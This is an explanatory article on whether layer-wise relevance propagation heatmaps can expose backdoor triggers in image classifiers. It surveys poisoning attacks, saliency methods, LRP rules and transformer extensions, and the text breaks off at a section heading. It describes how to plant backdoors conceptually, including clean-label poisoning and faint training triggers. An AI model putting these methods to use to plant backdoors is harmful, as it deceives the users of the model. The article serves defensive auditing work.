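# Can layer-wise relevance propagation reveal a backdoor trigger in an image classifier?

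## Backdoors, heatmaps and what an auditor has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model so that a particular input pattern, the trigger, produces an output the attacker chose. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, which makes a backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output by dividing the output score among the pixels of the input image and showing the shares as a heatmap, the relevance map. If a backdoored classifier bases its answer on the trigger, the trigger's pixels should receive a large share of the score, and an auditor might see them stand out on the heatmap. Whether that happens depends partly on LRP and partly on what the auditor has available.

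In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) built such a backdoor into a network that sorts 32 × 32 pixel photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They took pictures of 50 km/h signs, put a small yellow-green square on each, changed the label to 80 km/h and trained the network on the result. The square measured at most 3 × 3 pixels, or 9 of the 1,024 in the image. The trained network classified 50 km/h signs with the square as 80 km/h signs.

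A network of this kind ends in one number per class, here 43 of them. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Explanation methods usually work on the class score $S_c$ rather than the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise a class score. They noted that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. An auditor also has to pick which score to explain. For the sign with the sticker, the maps for "80" and "50" differ. The sticker should show up in the map for "80", because the attacker trained the network to raise that score when the sticker is present.

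Tampering with the training set in this way is called data poisoning, and the class the attacker wants, here 80 km/h, is the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017), also with traffic signs as a case study. The attacker doesn't need to change the training procedure. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explains that the network minimises the same loss over clean and poisoned images together, so it learns the sticker as it would any other feature that predicts the label.

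The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. If $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, then in the notation of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, it is

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts every test image. By that formula, a perfect, clean classifier with ten equally common classes would already reach 10%. For the traffic signs the rate was 100%, even when only 2% of the training images in the 80 km/h class carried the sticker. Those images make up a far smaller share of the whole training set, and papers differ in which share they report.

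Accuracy on clean images barely moves. Turner and colleagues saw no apparent effect on it unless they poisoned every image of the target class.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. An attacker who trains the model can change any part of the training process, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that edit a finished model's weights directly. There may then be no poisoned images for an auditor to find.

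### Poisoned images with correct labels

Someone looking through the training images labelled 80 km/h would come across signs that plainly read 50. Turner and colleagues tested how easily such poisoned images can be found. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the training set by how poorly each label matched that classifier's predictions. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were visibly mislabelled.

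In label-consistent (or "clean-label") poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The naive version of this attack fails. When a quarter of a class's images carried the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class in ten. The network can already recognise a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with that class.

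So Turner and colleagues first made the images harder to recognise. One of their two methods takes an image $x$ with label $y$ and looks for a nearby image that a separately trained network, with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and weights $\theta$, gets as wrong as possible:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird, and the attacker then adds the trigger. With this method, 75 poisoned images were enough to push the attack success rate past 50% on half the classes. The training loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout, so the network recognised these images mainly by the trigger. This is encouraging for heatmaps, because the network has a real dependence on the trigger that they could display.

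In a second, less encouraging trick, the attacker can add a faint version of the pattern to the training images instead of replacing pixels with it, and save the full-strength version for the attack. Whenever the faint trigger alone succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The trigger can therefore be much harder to see in the training data than on the image the classifier eventually gets wrong.

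### Triggers with and without a location

A heatmap shows where relevance lies in an image, but some triggers have no particular location. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes local triggers, which sit at some position, from global ones, which spread over all or most of the image. The main kinds of trigger in the literature include both.

| Trigger | What the attacker changes | Location in the image |
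|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small block of pixels | Yes |
| Faint overlay | Mixes a pattern into the image at low strength | Only if the overlay covers a limited area |
| Warping | Bends the whole image slightly | No |
| Image style | Redraws the whole image in another texture | No |
| Natural object | Only the label of photographs that already contain the object | Yes, wherever the object happens to be |

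A trigger can be faint without being spread out, though papers often use "blended" for both properties. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a 3 × 3 corner patch mixed in at a weight of 0.2, which is faint but has a definite location. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), Barni, Kallas and Tondi laid a faint wave pattern over traffic signs without changing the labels. That trigger is spread out, so it has no single location to identify. In many cases, they had to make the wave fairly strong at test time to change the network's answer.

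Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021) is the standard warping attack. Networks are good at detecting slight, smooth warps that people tend to miss. Nguyen and Tran found that networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. This makes a heatmap harder to grade, because the network may not have learned what the attacker intended.

The style and natural-object triggers come from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), in which Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve backdoors in one network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The four patch triggers succeeded 92 to 98% of the time, and the four style triggers, such as jaguar fur and wood grain, succeeded 82 to 100% of the time. The four natural-object triggers succeeded only 31 to 43% of the time. To plant one of these, the researchers took photographs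 that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them "cicada".

Half of the patch and style triggers each worked on only one class of image. A green star made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but was supposed to have no effect on other classes, so the star and the wallet together cause the error. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that generate a different trigger for every image, which leaves no repeated pattern to notice.

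### Saliency maps

LRP is a saliency method, which means it gives each input pixel a number for its importance to the output. These numbers can be plotted as an image called a saliency map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colours, with red for pixels that push the explained score up and blue for pixels that push it down.

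Many such methods exist because importance has no agreed mathematical definition, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Eight of these methods are commonly compared with LRP in experiments. Below, $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

- The gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues, who turned it into a saliency map for deep image classifiers, drop the sign and keep the largest value across the three colour channels.
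- Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, to the real one, and multiplies the average by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$. The results sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.
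- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops at the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel of that layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up, which gives a coarse map of regions.
- DeepLIFT runs the network on a reference input as well, and passes back through the layers the difference that each unit's activation makes relative to the reference.
- Occlusion covers part of the image, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the score drops. It goes back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).
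- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), greys out random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers. The weights of the linear model are the importances.

The gradient and gradient times input measure different things. Take a score $S = x_1 + 10x_2$ with $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 1$. The gradient rates $x_2$ ten times as important as $x_1$, while gradient times input rates $x_1$ ten times as important as $x_2$, because $x_1$ contributes 100 of the 110 points. The original BadNets trigger is a black-and-white pattern. Wherever black has the value zero, gradient times input gives the black squares zero importance, however strongly the network responds to them. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives them zero importance.

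Occlusion avoids this, but its maps depend on the size of the covering square. Ancona and colleagues show that squares of different sizes give quite different maps of the same photograph, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger does not know what size to use.

None of the eight works well on a trigger that has no location. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of LIME, noting that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain why. The same would be true of a backdoor triggered by wood grain over the whole image.

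### Shortcuts without an attacker

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the object, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

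The snow and the sticker work in much the same way. Schulth and colleagues treat label-consistent poisoning and accidental artefacts as conceptually the same, except that only poisoning involves an adversary. Experiments on watermarks and snow are therefore relevant to backdoors.

Spurious features resemble backdoors only up to a point. Usually nobody has designed them to be learnable or to escape notice. They are often a natural part of the scene, so someone reading a heatmap could take them for sensible context. They are also often weaker. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations. A method that finds a sticker with a 100% attack success rate could easily miss a watermark that only changes the prediction in close cases. Spectral signatures, a technique that looks for statistical traces of poisoning in a network's internal features,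 has shown a similar gap. According to Schulth and colleagues, earlier experiments found that it detects standard backdoors well but does only slightly better than guessing on accidental artefacts. The fork trigger falls somewhere between a backdoor and a spurious feature, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to connect forks with food.

### Three audit situations

An LRP heatmap spreads a score over the pixels of a single image, so it can show a trigger only if that image contains the trigger. LRP's usefulness to an auditor therefore depends on which images the auditor has. Three situations cover most cases, and they roughly match how Guo and colleagues group defences, by whether the defender works on the inputs, the training set or the model.

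In situation A, the auditor has an image and knows that the model misclassified it. For example, a car's camera recorded a 50 sign with a sticker on it, and the software read it as 80. These are the best conditions for LRP, because the auditor knows which score to explain and, if a backdoor caused the error, the trigger is in the image. The error may still have been an ordinary mistake, so the heatmap also has to help the auditor tell the two apart.

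In situation B, the auditor has a training set in which some images carry the trigger, but doesn't know which ones. Classification errors don't reveal them, because a successfully backdoored network assigns the poisoned images to the class on their labels. The auditor has to compute heatmaps for thousands of images and look for a group that stands out. The triggers may also be the faint versions that the attacker made for training. Schulth and colleagues work on an easier version of this situation, since they assume that the defender already knows which class to suspect.

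In situation C, the auditor has only the model and some clean images, as is normal for someone who downloads a trained network or pays another company to train one. LRP heatmaps of these images won't show the trigger, because the images don't contain it. Casper and colleagues point out that no method that analyses a given set of images can discover a trojan unless the trigger is already in those images. The auditor therefore has to find or construct an image that activates the backdoor before a heatmap can help.

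This last distinction is less sharp when the trigger is a natural object such as a fork, because the auditor's clean photographs may well include one. At the 31% success rate that Casper and colleagues measured, the classifier would label roughly one in three such photographs "cicada", which would put the auditor in situation A.

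## What conservation guarantees and what it leaves open

An auditor who has a triggered image still needs to know whether LRP puts relevance on the trigger. Unlike many other saliency methods, LRP has a conservation property, which means the pixel scores add up to the class score. That is some reason to trust the map, but the scores can add up correctly even when the relevance is on the wrong pixels.

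### From the class score to the pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, described LRP for any classifier that computes its answer in layers. For a neural network it works like this:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation (the output value) of every neuron.
2. Pick the class to explain, and set the relevance of its output neuron to the class score. The other output neurons get zero.
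3. Go backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each.
4. Stop at the pixels.

Step 2 can use any class, not only the one the network chose. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short account from the group that co-developed the method, notes that a map can explain any possible prediction.

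Most of the method's behaviour depends on how step 3 divides the relevance. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $b_j$ for the bias, a constant that neuron $j$ adds to its input. Neuron $j$ then computes

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each input relevance in proportion to its signed contribution:

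$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

If there are no biases, the fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to one, so neuron $j$ passes on exactly what it received. Adding up a whole layer and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \, \frac{\sum_i a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j .$$

The same holds at every layer, which gives conservation for the whole network:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{pixels}} R_i = \dots = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{layer } l} R_j = \dots = S_c(x)$$

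Bach and colleagues used conservation to define LRP, so any rule that satisfies it counts as a version of the method. They also warned that conservation neither determines a unique decomposition nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's contribution. The total is correct, but every pixel gets the same sign as the score, so when the score is positive, pixels that count against the class show up as evidence for it.

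### The other rules

LRP-0 runs into trouble when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Then $z_j$ is close to zero, and dividing by it produces huge relevances of both signs. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, and leaving out biases,

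$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j .$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} R_j$$

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately over the positive and the negative contributions. With $z^- = \min(0, z)$ for the negative part,

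$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule again. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign.

Practitioners usually combine rules in a composite. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2021) recommends the epsilon rule for the layers near the output and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below them. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, it suggests starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, since that rule has no parameter to tune.

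The pixels get a rule of their own, because these rules assume inputs that are never negative and pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. The usual choice, the $z^B$ rule, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$. It replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ by

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^- .$$

LRP-0 gives no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the $z^B$ rule instead gives a black pixel a contribution of $-w_{ij}^-$, which is positive whenever the weight is negative. The $z^B$ map can therefore show the black squares of the original BadNets trigger if the network responds to their darkness.

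### One network, six maps

A network with two inputs is enough to show how much the choice of rule matters. Let $x_1$ be the object and $x_2$ the trigger, both equal to 1, and let $f$ be the score of the target class:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2) = 1, \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_2 - x_1) = 2, \quad f = -h_1 + 2h_2 = 3$$

Under LRP-0, $h_1$ receives a relevance of $-1$ and $h_2$ receives 4, which are their contributions to $f$. The object contributes 4 to $h_1$ and the trigger contributes $-3$, for a sum of 1, so $h_1$ passes $-4$ to the object and 3 to the trigger. The object contributes $-1$ to $h_2$ and the trigger contributes 3, for a sum of 2, so $h_2$ passes $-2$ to the object and 6 to the trigger. In total, the object receives $-6$ and the trigger receives 9.

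Under the positive-only rule, the trigger gets all 3 points, because only $h_2$ contributes positively to $f$ and only the trigger contributes positively to $h_2$.

| How the score is divided | Object | Trigger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −6 | 9 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −12 | 15 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −3.2 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | −1.4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
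| Even split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

All six conserve the score. The even split does so as well as LRP-0, yet it gives an auditor no information. Samek and colleagues list it as "flat" redistribution, a rule for deliberately making maps coarser. Conservation fixes the total relevance but not where it is placed, so the fact that LRP's relevances add up to the score doesn't mean LRP must reveal a trigger.

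We can compare these maps with the effect of removing each input. Setting the trigger to zero lowers $f$ from 3 to $-4$, while setting the object to zero raises it to 6. The trigger therefore supports the target class and the object counts against it. LRP-0, the gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ give both inputs the correct sign, but the positive-only rule misses the object's effect.

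None of the maps gives the removal effects, and no conserving method could, because those effects are $-3$ for the object and 7 for the trigger. They add up to 4 instead of 3 because the two inputs interact. Shapley values, from game theory, average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here they are $-3.5$ and 6.5, which add up to 3. Exact Shapley values for an image would require running the network on every subset of its pixels, so researchers estimate them from samples.

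The exact amounts matter less to an auditor than whether the trigger stands out. It does in every row except the last, but a network with two inputs is a very easy test.

### What conservation is good for

Conservation rules out some bad maps. A neuron with no relevance has none to pass on, so LRP can highlight a region only if some of the class score traces back to it. The gradient has no such link to the score. Samek and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. If such a classifier had large weights in the corner where the sticker goes, its gradient map would highlight that corner on clean signs too. LRP-0 gives each pixel its weight times its value, so the map changes when the sticker appears.

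Conservation also gives relevance a unit. A relevance of 2 stands for two points of class score, so an auditor can add up the relevance of a sticker's nine pixels and compare the total with that of the rest of the sign, or of the same corner in other images. Without conservation, doubling every value on a map would not change its meaning.

In the worked example, the trigger's share of the relevance under LRP-0 is 9 out of a total of 3, or 300%, because the object's negative relevance lowers the total. Shares behave like ordinary percentages only under a rule that yields no negative relevance.

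The class score is also a slightly arbitrary quantity to divide among the inputs. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding $5x_1$ to every class score would leave the probabilities unchanged for every image. At $x_1 = 1$, however, it would add 5 points of relevance to $x_1$ in the LRP-0 map. An auditor can avoid this by explaining the difference between two scores, such as "80" minus "50", because anything common to both cancels under LRP-0.

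Conservation also holds at the hidden layers, so LRP gives a relevance for each channel of a convolutional layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) use these channel relevances in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* because a heatmap shows where the important features are but not what the network recognised there. A bright patch over the sticker would not show whether the network had learned the sticker's colour, shape or position.

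### Relevance that never reaches the pixels

Real networks have biases, and a bias takes a share of the relevance like any other input. Consider a network with a single hidden neuron:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f = 4h$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $h$ is 1 and $f$ is 4. The contributions to $h$ are 1, 1 and $-1$, so LRP-0 gives each input 4 and the bias $-4$. The total is still 4 with the bias included, but the heatmap shows only the pixels, and they add up to 8. Bach and colleagues give the general formula. What neuron $j$ passes on to its inputs is

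$$R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right),$$

so for a neuron with positive relevance a positive bias absorbs some of it and a negative bias adds to it.

A backdoored classifier could plausibly contain a neuron like the one in this example. If each input is either 0 or 1, the neuron responds only when both are 1, which is how a detector for a complete trigger pattern could work. Such a detector needs a negative bias as its threshold, and the trigger's pixels would then receive more relevance in total than the class score.

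One remedy is to divide the bias's share equally among the inputs. In the example, each pixel then gets 2, and the total is 4 again. In a larger network, this would give relevance to inputs that contributed nothing, so restoring the total can make the distribution of relevance less accurate.

The epsilon rule loses relevance as well. For positive $z_j$, neuron $j$ passes on

$$R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right).$$

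A tiny $\varepsilon$ makes almost no difference. With an exaggerated $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers, the object in the earlier two-input network receives $-2.5$ and the trigger 4.1, which sum to 1.6 instead of 3. Samek and colleagues consider this loss useful because it removes neurons with weak net input and makes the map less noisy. A faint trigger that activates its neurons only weakly could disappear along with the noise.

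### LRP-0 and the gradient

In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, LRP-0 gives exactly the same map as gradient times input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, who extend the statement to max-pooling layers, credit the result to three earlier papers, one of them by Ancona and colleagues. The proof goes backwards through the layers. Suppose that at some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the score:

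$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1. An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so in the LRP-0 formula the $z_j$ in the denominator cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

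Inactive neurons have no relevance and contribute nothing, and the last step is the chain rule. The statement therefore holds for the next layer down, and so on to the pixels, where it becomes $R_i = x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In the two-input network, the gradient is $-6$ for the object and 9 for the trigger, the same as the LRP-0 map.

Biases don't affect the cancellation as long as $z_j$ includes them. They affect only the total, because gradient times input is guaranteed to add up to the score only in a network without biases. In such a network, the gradient is also constant along the straight line from an all-zero (black) image to the real one, so integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same map as gradient times input.

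An auditor who runs LRP-0 on a ReLU network therefore learns nothing that gradient times input wouldn't show. Both methods assign zero relevance to pixels with value zero, and both produce equally noisy maps. In deep networks the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, a problem known as shattered gradients, so Samek and colleagues would use LRP-0 only in the top few layers. Anything LRP adds to the gradient comes from its other rules, so results for "LRP" mean little unless the researchers report which rules they used.

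### Equal networks with different maps

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights and layers. An explanation method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks the same map. LRP-0 has this property in ReLU networks, since the gradient depends only on the function. The other rules can lack it, as two small networks show:

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad f_B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

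For pixel values of zero or more, both networks output the trigger value $x_2$, and the object $x_1$ has no effect. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ both scores are 1, and LRP-0 assigns the full score to the trigger in both networks. The positive-only rule does the same for network A. In network B it leaves out the negative term that cancels the object and assigns the full score to $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. It then splits that relevance equally between the two inputs, so the object gets half despite having no effect on the score. With $\gamma = 1$, the gamma rule still gives the object a third.

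So the rules that make maps less noisy do it partly by ignoring cancellation, and cancellation can be the reason a feature doesn't matter. How often trained networks contain arrangements like network B can't be derived from the algebra and has to be measured.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier violations involving ReLUs and batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. The standard fix for batch normalisation is to merge it with the neighbouring layer before running LRP, which can change the relevance map even though the network still computes the same function.

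### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far may look like arbitrary recipes. Deep Taylor decomposition derives most of them from one idea. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input. If the score is zero at the reference point $\tilde{x}$, then

$$S_c(x) \approx \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}),$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. This works badly for a deep network as a whole. Bach and colleagues note that a search for a nearby reference image can end at one that people can't tell apart from the original, and the difference between the two then explains very little.

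Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It models the relevance of neuron $j$ as the neuron's activation times a constant $c_j$. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion has no error, and input $i$ receives $(a_i - \tilde{a}_i) w_{ij} c_j$. The choice of reference activations $\tilde{a}$ determines the rule:

- Shrinking all inputs to zero gives LRP-0.
- Shrinking them almost to zero gives the epsilon rule. The neuron is still slightly active at that point, and the leftover activation is the relevance that $\varepsilon$ absorbs.
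- Shrinking all inputs, but those with positive weights faster, until the neuron just switches off gives the gamma rule.
- Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights until it switches off gives the positive-only rule.

Samek and colleagues explain that the epsilon and gamma rules give cleaner maps than LRP-0 because they compare a neuron's input with a reference point closer to the real activations. LRP-0's reference point is an input of zero.

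A weak point in the derivation is that it treats $c_j$ as constant when it isn't. Under the positive-only rule in the two-input network, $h_2$ receives all of $f$, so its constant is $f/h_2 = 1.5$. Dimming the trigger by 10% lowers that to 1.24. Samek and colleagues argue that in a real network, nested sums dilute the dependence of $c_j$ on any one activation. That is plausible for wide layers, but treating $c_j$ as constant is still an approximation.

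The derivation also doesn't determine which reference point is correct. The theory excludes two rows of the table, because the even split and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ have no Deep Taylor derivation, but it still allows $(-6, 9)$, $(-3.2, 6.2)$ and $(0, 3)$ for the same network. The reference points for different neurons don't have to correspond to any single image. A derivation for each layer also doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network. The positive-only rule has such a derivation, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps barely depend on the network's last layers.

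### Attention and normalisation layers

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens exchange information through attention. In an attention layer each token's output is a weighted average of "value" vectors $V$. The network computes the weights $A$ from the image itself, by comparing "query" and "key" vectors:

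$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

LRP-0 defines a contribution as an activation times a weight that stays fixed after training. In the attention product $O = AV$, both factors depend on the image, so LRP needs another way to divide relevance between them. The softmax also complicates LRP because it outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ zero inputs, as if it had a bias.

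Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales every token to a standard size, causes the most trouble. Doubling a token's values leaves the output practically unchanged, and for any function with that property, gradient times input sums to zero, so the token's relevance cancels out unless a special rule is used. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) describe the same failure as a bias effect, because the bias term in a straightforward linear approximation of LayerNorm absorbs about 99% of the relevance.

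*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable transformer explanations. Its solution, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in LayerNorm as constants, so all the relevance of $O$ goes to $V$. Achtibat and colleagues kept the solution for LayerNorm. For the attention product, their AttnLRP gives half the relevance to $A$ and half to $V$, and it passes the half for $A$ on through the softmax. If $u_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the matching output and $R'_i$ the relevance of that output, the rule is

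$$R_i = u_i \Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_k R'_k\Big),$$

and a hidden bias term absorbs the rest.

Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They replaced patches with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves, where larger is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, against 1.54 for integrated gradients and 0.80 for gradient times input. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule in its linear layers and 6.06 with the gamma rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from the gamma rule and very little from the new treatment of attention. The value of $\gamma$ also needs tuning, which is harder for an auditor who doesn't know what a correct map would look like.

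Splitting products equally again violates implementation invariance. You et al. give the example $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. The inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Setting any one input to zero lowers $y$ by 24 in both networks. They then trained a small attention model without a softmax on handwritten digits and computed its matrix products in two equivalent orders. The two sets of AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither correlated much with the effect of removing single pixels (0.07 and $-0.07$).

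In their text experiments, CP-LRP's correlation with the effect of deleting words was 0.52 on one set of film reviews, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, but the two were practically equal on a second set. Samek and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, where some neurons act as gates that scale a signal. Giving all the relevance to the signal worked better than splitting it equally with the gate. Neither result is about images, so they are weak evidence on which rule would show a trigger in a vision transformer.

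Transformers also lose relevance in other places. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations didn't redistribute relevance through the blocks between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that existing methods violate conservation by ignoring positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position. A backdoor that works only when the sticker is in one corner might depend on that information. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods handled skip connections inaccurately, so they changed how relevance divides between an attention layer and the skip connection around it.

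Newer designs such as Swin and EfficientViT merge patches between stages or use other forms of attention. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces their layers to four types of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Each type has its own conserving rule, and a network made only of these operations conserves relevance apart from the effects of biases and the epsilon term. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such networks without the extra rules, relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the class score.

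Those faulty maps still did well on localisation tests. One common test checks only whether the brightest pixel lies on the object, and a map whose values sum to zero still has a brightest pixel. The test is also easy to pass. Nishankar and colleagues found that using the same central blob as the map for every image got a near-perfect score on datasets of large, centred objects.

A rule that conserves more relevance can be worse at localisation. In the same work, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while sending all of it through the value vectors, as CP-LRP does, kept 0.82. Yet the softmax rule located objects better on a standard vision transformer. Nishankar and colleagues chose the rule that conserves more, despite its lower localisation score. An auditor looking for a sticker might reasonably choose the softmax rule instead.

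## The parameter and label randomisation tests

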